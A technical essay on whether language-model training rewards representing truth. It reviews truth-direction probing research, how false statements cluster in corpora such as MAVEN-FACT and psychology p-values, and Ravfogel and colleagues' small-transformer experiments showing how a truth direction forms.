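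TruthfulQA measures what models answer, and a model could represent a superstition as false while still predicting that people will repeat it. In some cases, lowering the loss requires the model to distinguish an unpopular truth from an ordinary error. Suppose 30% of writers are well informed and reject the mirror superstition, while the rest repeat it. On the next claim, the informed writers are right with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.60. Using what a writer said about mirrors then lowers the average loss in predicting whether the next claim is true by 0.11 bits, but only if the model treats the unpopular answer as a sign of a reliable writer. A model that trusted the majority would instead lower its estimate for the informed writers and raise it for the others.

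Lowering loss on factual text gives the model an incentive to track what well-informed writers say. Their statements are closer to the truth than common opinion, but tracking them does not help the model avoid errors that these writers share.

### Renaming the world

A more general objection says that no amount of text could make the training objective favour our world over a different one. Take a corpus and swap the words "Paris" and "Rome" throughout. Any model of the original corpus can be turned into a model of the new one by swapping the input and output vectors of the two words (assuming that each is a single token). If $\pi$ is the swap, $D$ the corpus and $M$ the model, then

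$$\text{loss}(M_\pi, \pi(D)) = \text{loss}(M, D)$$

The two models also have the same hidden states for corresponding sentences. A direction that marks "The capital of France is Paris" as true in the original model marks "The capital of France is Rome" as true in the other, and it helps prediction equally in both.

The mathematics is right, but a complete swap changes only the language, not the facts. In the new corpus, "Rome" stands on the Seine and contains the Eiffel Tower, so "Rome" is its word for Paris. Making the corpus false would require changing some sentences and leaving others. If only the sentences about capitals changed, the corpus would still place the French president, parliament and ambassadors in Paris. A model could no longer predict their location from the usual pattern for capitals, and would have to learn France as an exception.

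Distances are a cleaner example. Fifty cities have 1,225 distances between them, but on a flat map all of these can be calculated from 100 numbers, two coordinates for each city. A model that has learned the map can predict distances that the corpus never states. If the corpus gives one distance twice, once correctly and once with a misprint, the two figures are equally frequent, but only the correct one matches the map. Misprints have no such shared structure, so learning one doesn't help the model predict the next.

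Ravfogel and colleagues list several such dependencies that their artificial corpus lacks: if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C; nobody is both alive and dead; and only places have capitals. They add that these constraints limit which false statements are plausible. The constraints strengthen the incentive to represent truth in one respect, because a model can use them to catch errors in facts it has never memorized. But they also weaken it, because falsehoods are easier to predict when only a few wrong answers are plausible, so knowing that a passage is unreliable reduces the loss by less.

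The reply establishes only that models have an incentive to represent claims that fit together. The map of an invented country in a fantasy series fits together as well as a real one, and astrology largely fits together too. Lin and colleagues count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false, but writers on star signs follow shared rules, which a model can learn much as it learns geography. Geography is more useful because it helps to predict text about trade, weather, wars and train timetables, while star signs help to predict little besides other text about star signs. A false system connected to as many other subjects would be as useful for prediction as the truth, and researchers can test this by training models on errors that follow a consistent rule.

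### Why the philosophy leaves the question open

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's argument that a system which only predicts words cannot be sensitive to truth. Emily Bender and colleagues, who coined "stochastic parrot", argue similarly that language models have no model of the world. Shanahan also holds that anything with beliefs must be able to update them. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann doubt this, and say that language models would meet the requirement anyway, since they change during training and, temporarily, in response to their context.

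There is also an argument that successful systems must track truth. W. V. Quine joked that creatures whose inductions always fail show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind", and many philosophers have held that true beliefs are useful because they lead to successful action. Levinstein and Herrmann see this as a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but not as proof, because the argument fails in some environments. Evolution can favour creatures that misperceive the payoffs in certain strategic interactions, and in other environments a fixed response does better than learning.

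Both exceptions have plausible counterparts in text. When most writers share a misconception, a model predicts their text better by expecting the misconception. If earlier claims have no bearing on later ones, no strategy beats always expecting the usual answer. The philosophical arguments show that $I(F;Z\mid C)$ can be positive when $F$ is the truth of earlier claims, but they can't show that it is positive.

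Levinstein and Herrmann suggest finding out which latent variables models use, and then asking whether any of them could count as being about the world. In a later article, Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that language models represent the world. They argue that neither training on word prediction nor an explanation based on memorization and "shallow shortcuts" refutes this view. Even if they are right, a model could represent the world without representing whether sentences are true. For example, it could represent the geography of France accurately but have no variable that records whether the last sentence about France was correct.

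### Which proxies would pass as beliefs

The four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) can also be applied to the rivals to truth. Style fails on coherence because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" can both be written like an encyclopedia entry, so a style detector would give them similar values, while a belief would give them opposite ones. Style could still meet the other three standards, since it may be accurate on a suitable dataset, work the same way across subjects, and affect the model's predictions.

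Common opinion is harder to rule out. Most people who accept a sentence reject its negation, so a representation of common opinion is fairly coherent. A coherence test can expose a mixed property such as "true and commonly believed" if it uses obscure truths, though not if it uses only well-known facts. When few people believe a truth, neither that truth nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence can't exclude such properties, since the probability that a sentence has one and the probability that it lacks it always add up to one. But coherence compares a sentence with its negation, and both can lack the property. Truth in some other possible world, a rival on Herrmann and Levinstein's list, passes every test of coherence. This is the renaming problem again, and only accuracy about our world can exclude it.

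They considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, because whoever chooses the training text could deceive a model completely, and its false beliefs might then be the best ones its evidence allowed. They kept accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test, and because true beliefs explain success in a way that merely reasonable ones don't. This choice matters to the question of incentives because a misled model would have lowered its loss as much as any other.

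Under the standard of use, a representation of truth should guide a model's output, so damaging it should make the output worse. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain, but recommends a newspaper once someone pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. But nobody knows in general what a model does with its beliefs, and a system that aimed to deceive would also need accurate beliefs.

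Herrmann and Levinstein also asked for probes that measure degrees of confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) responded to this request in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They object that most probes classify every statement as true or false, although a model may have no information about some of them. Their datasets include statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and their probe has a third category, "neither". In 16 models, they found a separate signal for this category and that the models did not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically.

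A check against memory would produce this pattern, because a claim can match what the model has stored, conflict with it, or concern something the model has not stored. But the invented names are also unfamiliar words, so the third signal could be a response to the words themselves.

### Familiar words in place of known facts

The stored facts that a model might check a claim against may themselves be little more than associations between words. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught pretrained models 40 invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of texts stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. After training on these, Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly, but it gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city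 of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". The model had mostly learned that the words go together. On questions that require combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it was right 38.8% of the time. A model almost nine times larger was right 35% of the time.

The other set of texts never stated the facts directly. Each passage gave several cities a colour each and then said which colour the capital of Andoria had. Training on these raised the 8B model's score on the combined questions to 92.5%. When a text states the fact directly, the association between "Andoria" and "Copperton" is enough to predict the last word. But in a passage with three cities in three colours, a model that doesn't know which city is the capital has a loss of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits on the final colour. Word association doesn't help, because all three cities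 appear equally often. Some of the improvement may come from practice with two-step questions, since working out the capital's colour also takes two steps.

A model that has learned only which words go together can often distinguish true claims from false ones, because familiar claims in ordinary affirmative prose are usually true. For example, "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" would be a more familiar combination of words than "The capital of Andoria is Northbridge". This shortcut fails on negations and on facts that have to be inferred. Pretraining probably favours it less than this experiment did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have learned common facts well because huge corpora present them in many different ways.

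### Predictions that separate truth from its proxies

Truth and its proxies usually agree, so only unusual cases can tell them apart.

| Case | If the model checks claims for truth | If it relies on a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim in a reliable-looking style | It expects more falsehoods afterwards | With a style proxy, it still expects truths |
| A false claim about something the model never learned | No change in its expectations | With a style proxy, a careless tone lowers them anyway |
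| A true claim that most people reject | The truth signal marks it as true | With common opinion, the signal marks it as false |
| A familiar claim with "not" added | The signal reverses | With word association, it barely changes |
| A false claim that fits a consistent false system | The signal marks it as false | With coherence, it can mark it as true |
| The order of learning | The signal appears after the relevant facts | With a style proxy, it can appear before them |
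| Pushing hidden states along the truth direction | Later factual answers change and the tone stays | With a style proxy, the tone changes too |

The rows rule out different rival explanations. A model that passes the test of a false claim in a reliable-looking style isn't relying on style alone, but it could still be comparing the claim with common opinion. The row on unpopular truths is the most informative about common opinion. It is also the hardest to test, because the model must have had some way to learn the unpopular answer and the experimenters must be sure that answer is right.

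The screening-off argument also implies that if two corpora contain the same claims but only one labels each passage with its source, the model trained without labels should have the stronger incentive to check claims. Labels should completely remove that incentive only if every source is uniformly reliable. In the forum with careful and careless writers, a label lowers the loss by 0.14 bits on average over the whole corpus, and checking the previous statement still lowers it by another 0.10 bits on the forum's posts.

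## Whether true statements appear near other true statements in real text

The argument for a truth variable requires false statements to appear together in ordinary writing more often than by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels 112,276 events in 4,480 documents by whether each one happened, might have happened or did not happen. They kept only the events in the training portion that were labelled as definitely having happened ("certain-true") or definitely not having happened ("certain-false"). This left 71,274 event mentions in 2,913 articles.

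### The measurement

Of these mentions, 2.09% were certain-false. If the labels were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. So if one mention in an article is certain-false, another mention in that article has a 4.3% chance of being certain-false, compared with 2.1% for mentions overall.

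Ravfogel and colleagues also compared whole articles. Even if every article had the same underlying rate, the observed shares would differ by chance, especially in short articles. The actual variation was 23% larger than chance would produce. A chi-squared test, which adds up how far each article departs from the common rate, gave about 4,170, compared with about 2,900 expected by chance. The probability of getting a value that large by chance is about 10⁻⁴⁸.

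The labels do cluster, but the factor of two is less certain because a few long articles could account for much of it. An article with 40 mentions contributes 780 pairs, while one with 10 contributes only 45. Determining what the labels mean is harder than estimating how strongly they cluster.

### What "certain-false" means

Li and colleagues took their labels from FactBank, an earlier collection of news text. In *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, Saurí (2008) calls events labelled "certainly not" counterfacts, meaning situations that did not take place. In her example, "The size of the contingent was not disclosed," the disclosure is the counterfact, though the sentence itself may be true. She adds in a footnote that annotators should go by the information in the text, not by their own beliefs and knowledge.

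MAVEN-FACT's labels also record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is accurate. Li and colleagues told annotators to ignore outside knowledge and to mark the words that justified each "certainly not" label, such as "did not". In one of their examples, a driver brakes and reverses the engine but is "unable to" stop in time. The stop is labelled certain-false, even though the sentence correctly reports that it didn't happen. If an article confidently named the wrong winner of a battle, annotators following the rules would label the victory certain-true.

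Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that "false assertions are not sprinkled at random", but their figures show only that negated events cluster. This is at best indirect evidence about false assertions. It shows that one property of statements tends to persist through a document, which makes it a little more plausible that others do.

The filter also removed many of the claims most likely to be false. Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *From structure to interpretation*, explain that in FactBank an event's status always depends on a source. When the newspaper Izvestiya says that G-7 leaders pretended everything was fine in Russia's economy, "everything was fine" is a fact according to the leaders, a counterfact according to Izvestiya, and undecided for the author who reports both. Li and colleagues simplified this by treating the document as the standard source and labelling events that rest on someone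 else's word as only possible. One article reports claims, denied by the militants, that they bombed a bus because its operator refused to pay them protection money. The payment is labelled "possibly not", so the filter excluded it along with everything else that wasn't certain.

Some of the clustering may come from the annotation rules. Li and colleagues had annotators use links between events. Under one rule, if an event certainly did not happen, neither did the events marked as its preconditions. One negated event could therefore lead annotators to give the same label to others in the same article.

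Subject matter is another possible cause. The documents come from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected for *MAVEN*, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. Military conflicts make up 32.5% of the collection, hurricanes 10.7% and concert tours 5.7%. An article about a failed siege or a cancelled tour tends to mention several things that didn't happen. A model could predict these negations from the topic without checking any claim.

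Using only Wikipedia articles would have been an advantage if the labels had recorded false assertions. The articles share a source and a house style, so differences between sources could not have produced the clustering.

### The size of the incentive

Suppose, for illustration, that the labels did record false assertions. The probability that both mentions in a pair are false would then be 0.0009, that only the first is false 0.0200, that only the second is false 0.0200, and that both are true 0.9591. Relative to treating the mentions as independent, the gain (the mutual information) is about 0.0003 bits, compared with as much as 1 bit in the idealized passage with two claims.

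But evidence accumulates over a document. The average article has about 24 certain mentions, so a model predicting the last one could use the 23 before it. The effect can be estimated by assuming that each article has its own rate of certain-false events and that these rates follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for proportions) with the measured average and pair probability.

| What the model can use | Gain on the next mention (bits) |
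|---|---|
| One earlier mention | 0.0003 |
| 23 earlier mentions | 0.0045 |
| The article's exact rate | 0.014 |
| Perfect clustering, with each article all true or all false | 0.146 |

The gain over a whole article is about 0.06 bits. This is close to the gain of 0.08 bits per passage in the artificial corpus with 99% truthful passages, where a truth direction did form. But the artificial passages had four tokens, while these introductions average about 285, so the gain per token here is only about 0.0002 bits.

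A larger corpus doesn't raise this average, but it gives the model more chances to learn a weak regularity despite the noise, because consistent changes to the parameters add up over many updates while random ones largely cancel. The gain for a pair of mentions has a standard deviation of about 0.03 bits, so clearly distinguishing the average from zero by direct measurement would take roughly 300,000 pairs. At Wikipedia's density of events in this collection, a trillion tokens would contain some 90 billion mentions.

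Training is much noisier than direct measurement because every update also reflects errors on all the other tokens. A truth check also has to compete for the model's limited capacity with features that reduce loss more. Trillions of tokens therefore make it possible but not likely that a model will learn from so small a gain. The calculation also assumes that the model has no other information. If the topic already predicts how many negations an article will contain, the remaining gain is even smaller.

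### Accuracy across websites

A better test would fact-check several claims in each article and record where the article came from. It could then compare pairs of claims from the same article with pairs from different articles on the same site. Checking one claim would help predict whether another claim in the article is true, beyond what the site already predicts, only if pairs from the same article were both false more often.

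Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) came close to having the data to test whether true statements appear near other true statements. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, they used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion web pages. They defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. Their method starts with a guess at each source's accuracy. It then estimates how likely each fact is to be correct from the accuracy of the sources that give it, re-estimates each source's accuracy from its facts, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

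For the 5.6 million websites with enough facts, the distribution of accuracy estimates peaked at 0.8, and 52% of sites scored higher. The default starting value was also 0.8, so the peak may partly reflect that assumption. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, estimated accuracy was nearly unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a site. A model that favoured the most prominent sources would therefore be using a poor substitute for accuracy.

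These differences are between sources. Dong and colleagues' method gives each source a single accuracy and treats its errors as independent of one another, as with the encyclopedia and the forum in the screening-off example. It can show that one source is more accurate than another, but it assumes there is no further clustering within a source. The method can also treat single pages as sources, and large differences in accuracy between pages of one site would be evidence of clustering within documents, but the distribution Dong and colleagues present is for whole websites.

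Overall error rates for encyclopedias or newspapers also don't show whether errors cluster within particular articles, and neither does a finding that a few sites publish most misinformation. An encyclopedia with errors in 5% of its statements might have one error in nearly every article, or most of its errors in a few very bad articles. Finding one error is a useful sign that the next sentence may be false only if the errors are concentrated in a few articles.

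### Conspiracy theories that travel together

According to *Still very much dead and alive* (2026), one of the most reliable findings in the psychology of conspiracy theories is that belief in one predicts belief in others, including unrelated, fictitious and even logically incompatible ones. Since most documents have one author, falsehoods should cluster within documents when a believer writes about more than one theory.

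There is some evidence that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in real text. In *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews*, Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2022) compared conspiracy texts with other texts about the same events. The conspiracy texts were less cohesive and often put unrelated topics together, according to the summary in *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* (2026). The University of Warwick, where Hills works, says that believers use other conspiracies as evidence for the one they are discussing.

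The underlying collection can't be used to separate falsehood from source, though. *LOCO* contains 23,937 conspiracy documents from 58 websites and 72,806 mainstream documents from 92. The sites came from ready-made lists of conspiracy and mainstream outlets, and no one checked the individual claims. A model that recognized the 58 conspiracy sites could predict stray conspiracy theories on their pages without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

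*COCO*, a dataset of annotated tweets about COVID-19, records which kinds of conspiracy theory occur in the same tweet. Opposition to vaccines often appears with claims about behaviour control, and claims of a deliberate pandemic often appear with claims about depopulation and a "new world order". These claims cluster within single tweets, but they belong to the same story. Someone who writes that a secret government planned the pandemic to reduce the population makes three of them in one sentence. A model that had learned the story could predict the third claim from the first two, as it could with the plot of a novel.

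Incompatible conspiracy theories are more informative, because no single consistent story can contain them. Conspiracy theorists are open both to the idea that Princess Diana faked her death and to the idea that an insider killed her. If belief in one predicts belief in the other, the shared cause must be more general than either story. It could be unreliability, which a truth variable would capture. But psychologists usually describe it as scepticism towards mainstream accounts, which a model can recognize from tone and vocabulary without knowing what happened to Diana. Scepticism differs from unreliability when a distrustful writer is right, as when officials really have covered something up.

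### Errors within single articles

The clearest evidence of clustering within documents comes from a narrow kind of statement, the statistical test results in psychology articles. Articles report each result with three quantities: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the size of the study) and a p-value, the probability of so extreme a result if there were no real effect. The first two determine the p-value, so software can recompute it and find mistakes without any knowledge of the subject. A mistake is called gross if it may change whether the result counts as statistically significant.

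*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* applied such software to 258,105 p-values in 16,695 articles and found 3,581 gross errors, or 1.4% of the p-values. These errors appeared in 12.9% of the articles, whereas random scattering would have put them in roughly 18 to 19%, so the affected articles had more errors each than expected by chance. If the errors follow the same type of distribution as in the MAVEN-FACT calculation, one gross error raises the chance that another p-value in the article is grossly wrong from 1.4% to between 5% and 10%, depending on how unevenly p-values are spread over articles. That corresponds to a gain of about 0.0007 to 0.002 bits per pair, several times the MAVEN-FACT figure.

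Differences between journals do not explain this clustering. Gross errors were about equally common in seven of the eight journals, and the exception was the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, with a rate of 2.5%. Counting affected articles can make the journal seem to explain the clustering, because articles in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* report unusually few p-values and so have fewer chances to contain a mistake. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found at least one error of any size in 23.8% of that journal's articles, compared with 63.0% across all the journals studied.

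The errors could still cluster by author rather than by article, since careless researchers may write several careless articles. For a model reading one article, that distinction matters only if the text contains other signs that the author is careless. A more serious limit is that the errors are in p-values. A model would have to recompute the p-values to notice the errors, and a wrong p-value is weak evidence about whether the article's other statements are true.

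Some of these errors also share a simpler cause. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article in which all 15 tests the software detected were inconsistent, nine of them grossly. The researchers suspected that its authors had reported the wrong degrees of freedom or used the wrong tail of the distribution, and excluded the article from their averages as an outlier. If they were right, one repeated mistake produced all 15 inconsistencies, and a model that inferred the mistake could predict each wrong figure exactly. A model that had learned only that the article was unreliable could predict no more than that the figures would be wrong.

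## A small transformer that learns to separate true from false

In ordinary text, true and false statements cluster only weakly, and the clustering is hard to separate from topic and source. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided both problems by using the artificial four-token passages described earlier, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", of which a share $\rho$ is truthful. They trained two versions of a small transformer on these passages. One has a single trainable matrix, which makes every step of its computation easy to follow, while in the other all the parameters are trainable.

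### One layer with one trainable matrix

The simpler version handles $N$ subjects and $N$ attributes, and each attribute belongs to exactly one subject. Its vectors have $4N+3$ entries: an input entry and an output entry for each of the $2N$ tokens, plus three for the first three positions in the passage. The vector for "France" has a 1 in the input entry for France and zeros everywhere else (a one-hot embedding). Since no two tokens share an entry, a hidden state shows exactly what each token has contributed to it.

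The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix $W$ to get that token's contribution. Ordinary transformers learn how much weight to give each earlier token. Here the weights are uniform, so the layer adds the plain average of all contributions so far to the current token's own vector:

$$h_t = v_t + \frac{Wv_1 + \dots + Wv_t}{t}$$

Here $v_t$ is the sum of a one-hot vector for the token at position $t$ and a one-hot vector for the position itself. The model then normalizes $h_t$ to length $\sqrt{4N+3}$. The output entries of the result are the scores for the next token, which the softmax converts to probabilities. The model has no feedforward network, so normalization is the only nonlinear step before the softmax.

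### What the matrix learns

Ravfogel and colleagues trained this model with 20 subjects and $\rho=0.8$, starting from a $W$ full of zeros. The trained matrix had a regular structure. Writing $e$ for input entries and $u$ for output entries, its effect on a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$ was approximately

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

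with all four coefficients positive. A subject adds its stored attribute to the output entries and subtracts itself from the input entries. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to in the input entries and subtracts itself from the output entries. The position vectors have a simpler effect, which is to raise or lower the scores of all attributes together relative to all subjects, depending on which kind of token is due next.

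The table shows the contributions for a true pair, "France Paris", and a false pair, "France Rome", when every coefficient is 1.

| Entry | From "France" | From "Paris" | Sum for "France Paris" | From "Rome" | Sum for "France Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, France | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Input, Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Output, Paris | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Output, Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

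All the terms cancel for the true pair, while four terms, each of size 1, remain for the false pair. The same happens with any other subject and attribute, because the cancellation depends only on whether the two belong together.

### From length to a truth direction

At the second token, the hidden state also contains that token's own vector and the vector for the second position, each with a single 1. The contributions of the two position vectors cancel when their coefficients are equal. For the true pair, no other terms remain, so the squared length of the hidden state is $1+1=2$. For the false pair, four other terms remain, and averaging over two tokens halves them. Each adds $(\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac14$, so the squared length is $2+4\cdot\tfrac14=3$.

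Normalization makes this difference visible in a single entry. The entry for the second position is 1 in both cases before normalization, but afterwards it is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ for the true pair and $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ for the false one. A linear probe using only this entry and a cut-off of 0.64 separates every true pair from every false pair.

The paper's separation theorem covers any matrix with this structure. A linear readout at the second token can separate true from false pairs if the model normalizes its hidden states and $\alpha_1\alpha_2+\beta_1\beta_2$ is not zero. This sum is never zero when the coefficients are positive. The printed proof omits the factor of one half when calculating the lengths, so its margin is too large (0.15 in this example instead of 0.065). This error does not affect whether the two classes separate.

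Without normalization, no linear readout can separate the true pairs from the false ones. Take two true pairs, "France Paris" and "Italy Rome", and the two false pairs made by swapping the cities. Before normalization, a hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the hidden states of the two true pairs add up to the same vector as those of the two false pairs. A linear readout would therefore give the two sets the same total score, and it cannot put both true pairs above the cut-off and both false pairs below it. This is true whatever $W$ has learned. As long as the attention weights are fixed, recognizing a match between two tokens takes a nonlinear step, and normalization is the only one in this model.

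### How the signal changes the prediction

The model predicts the second attribute from the hidden state at the second subject. After "France Paris Japan", the contributions of the first two tokens cancel, leaving mainly the score for Tokyo in the output entries. After "France Rome Japan", the hidden state also contains the four leftover terms. They make the vector longer, so normalization shrinks the score for Tokyo. One of these terms is a score for Paris equal to the score for Tokyo.

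The effect can be large. With 20 subjects, equal and large coefficients, and the position contributions left out for simplicity, the model gives Tokyo a probability of 94% after the true claim, but gives Tokyo and Paris 34% each after the false claim. On a false passage, a model that always stayed at 94% would have an average loss of about 8.9 bits on the second attribute, and the circuit lowers this to about 6.6 bits. The lowest possible loss is 4.3 bits, reached by spreading probability evenly over the 20 attributes, so the circuit achieves about half of the available improvement.

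Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this sharpening effect for matrices with the structure above, assuming that the two subjects differ and that the first attribute is not the correct answer for the second subject. After a correct first claim, the right attribute scores higher than every other token, by an amount that grows with the smaller of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and shrinks with the length of the hidden state. After an incorrect first claim, it ties exactly for the highest score with the first subject's attribute, because uniform attention gives both subjects equal weight.

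### Three gradient steps

A third theorem shows how training produces this structure in a further simplified model, without position vectors. Training starts from a matrix of zeros and takes three very large gradient steps, with a step size of $N/\rho$. The first two steps reduce the loss on the first attribute, and the third reduces the loss on the second attribute. Together they produce all four parts of the structure, with errors in each entry that shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

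In the first step, the model stores the facts by linking each subject to its correct attribute. In the second step, it begins to subtract each subject from that subject's own hidden state. The hidden state for "France" now contains both France and Paris, and shrinking the France entry raises the normalized score of Paris.

The third step produces the attribute's two contributions for a similar reason. At the second subject, Japan, the hidden state still contains two traces of the first subject, a negative entry for France and a positive score for Paris. These traces don't help predict Tokyo, and they lengthen the vector, which lowers Tokyo's normalized score. In a true passage "France" is always followed by "Paris", so the contribution of "Paris" can cancel both traces. If "France" is followed by "Rome" instead, the contribution of "Rome" would cancel traces of Italy, but there are none,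 so France's traces remain and the vector gains two more terms.

False passages contribute almost nothing to these three steps. Their attributes are random, so their effects on the matrix average out to entries of order $1/N$. According to the theorem, the circuit comes from true passages, where cancelling leftover traces sharpens the prediction, and its sensitivity to false claims is a side effect. The theorem therefore explains how a truth direction can form, but its explanation doesn't involve the incentive to infer whether a passage is truthful.

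The simple model broadly followed the same sequence in ordinary training. The link from subjects to attributes appeared first, then both kinds of self-subtraction, and finally the link from attributes back to subjects.

### Training every part of the network

In the second version, the network also learns its embeddings and attention weights. The main experiments used one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes, 256-dimensional vectors and $\rho=0.99$, with five training runs from different random starting points. At intervals during training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes on balanced sets of true and false passages.

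The model had memorized the facts after about 1,000 batches, long before truth became linearly readable at about 7,500. In between, it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 whether or not the first claim was true, which produces a very high loss on false passages. The truth direction then appeared abruptly at the second subject. By then the model had processed almost a million passages (128 per batch), of which nearly 10,000 were false. The probability of the correct attribute after a false claim began to fall at roughly the same time, so the truth direction appeared when the model began using it to improve its predictions.

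The trained network resembled the simple model in several ways. At the second subject, its attention approximately averaged the first subject and attribute. A probe did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it. The embeddings of a subject and its correct attribute had opposite signs along the direction in which the embeddings varied most, so correct pairs partly cancelled.

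In another variant, with uniform attention and embeddings initialized as one-hot vectors, this cancellation was complete. The vector for France became France minus Paris, and the vector for Paris became Paris minus France, so the two sum to zero before the value matrix is applied. The network had moved part of its memory of the facts from the matrix into the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues found much more variation between runs when the embeddings were trainable, and in some settings the learned matrix did not closely resemble the idealized one. The circuit with four coefficients is one of several ways to get the same result.

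The width of the vectors mattered more than the number of facts. The table shows the truth probe's AUC at the second subject when training ended.

| Subjects | 32 entries | 64 entries | 128 entries | 256 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With 32 entries, the probe never did better than guessing, perhaps because such narrow vectors can't store the facts the check requires. With 64 or more entries, a truth direction always formed, though it was less accurate when there were more facts to remember. The widest networks did slightly worse than those with 128 entries.

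In four of five runs with three layers, the first layer combined the subject and the attribute in the hidden state at the first attribute, so truth was already readable there. The second layer then copied the result to the second subject. The remaining run used the single-layer method, in which the second subject attends directly to both earlier tokens. A probe at the first attribute would miss truth in that network, although it had learned to use truth like the other four.

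Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the share of true passages, $\rho$, between 0.5 and 1. The truth direction appeared later when falsehoods were rarer, but still appeared at $\rho=0.999$. At that rate, a false passage appears about once every eight batches, and information about whether a passage is truthful lowers the loss by only 0.011 bits on average. The delay could come from the smaller reduction in loss or from the smaller number of false examples, since $\rho$ changes both. No theory yet predicts how long the delay lasts.

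### Sentences in place of symbols

Four-token passages are far from ordinary writing, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about things like where people were born and which languages they speak. They selected the 25 most common relations and made a false version of each statement by replacing its attribute with another from the same relation. For example, they replaced a person's birthplace with someone else's. They then joined the statements into pairs in which both were true or both were false, with 99% of the pairs true.

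The transformers trained on these pairs were closer to standard ones, with two attention heads and a feedforward network in each layer. Ravfogel and colleagues describe versions with two, five and nine layers. They trained each network on a single relation and repeated the training for five relations chosen at random.

In every case, the networks quickly memorized the facts, then developed a truth direction and became less certain of the second attribute when the first statement was false. For the relation between people and the places where they work, the last hidden layer of a one-layer network separated true from false almost perfectly by the end of training. The probe's accuracy rose early, dipped, and rose again, so a single measurement during the dip could have suggested that the network was losing the distinction. Memorization always took about the same time, but the networks differed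 in how quickly they lost confidence after a false statement.

These runs show that the result also holds with sentences and feedforward networks. They are weaker evidence about the particular circuit, because a feedforward network is also nonlinear and could recognize a mismatch without normalization. The experimenters still chose to pair true with true and false with false, so the runs don't show whether natural text would produce the same effect.

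### Training on true text alone

When $\rho=1$, every passage is true, so there is no incentive to track truth. A truth direction still forms if the attention is uniform, but not if it is trainable. This contrast is the paper's most useful result for telling whether a truth direction forms because of an incentive or as a by-product.

The theorem about gradient steps explains the result with uniform attention, since the circuit forms even when all the training passages are true. The average at the second subject necessarily includes the first subject and attribute, and the matrix learns to cancel them. When the trained model then receives its first false passage, the cancellation fails and the hidden state becomes longer. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the model also became less confident about the second attribute, as though it had learned that errors occur together.

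If intervening on a direction changes a large model's output, training seems to have rewarded that direction. Intervening on the direction in the model with uniform attention would also change the output, but training never rewarded it for separating true from false. The separation was a by-product of the cancellation, which training did reward. Evidence that a large model uses a truth direction therefore does not establish that tracking truth lowered its loss.

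With trainable attention, the network can ignore the first claim by attending only to the current token. This removes the claim's traces more directly than cancelling them does, and it does not increase the loss when every passage is true. The hidden state at the second subject then contains no information about the first claim, so no probe could recover that claim's truth value there.

Ravfogel and colleagues support this by calculating that, on true passages, the gradient on the attention weights favours the current token. They assume that the model still divides its probability between the first subject's attribute and the second's, although the matrix they start from has already removed that tie on true passages. Without the assumption, the gradient is much weaker but still favours the current token. They acknowledge that the calculation also doesn't explain why a truth direction does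 form with trainable attention when $\rho$ is below 1.

The incentive could explain this, because once the corpus contains false passages, a network that ignores the first claim has a high loss on each of them and can reduce that loss only by attending to the claim. The trained network developed a truth direction when the gain was 0.011 bits but not when it was zero. This comparison is better evidence of an incentive than any probe of a single model, because the networks have the same design and their training corpora differ only in their share of false passages.

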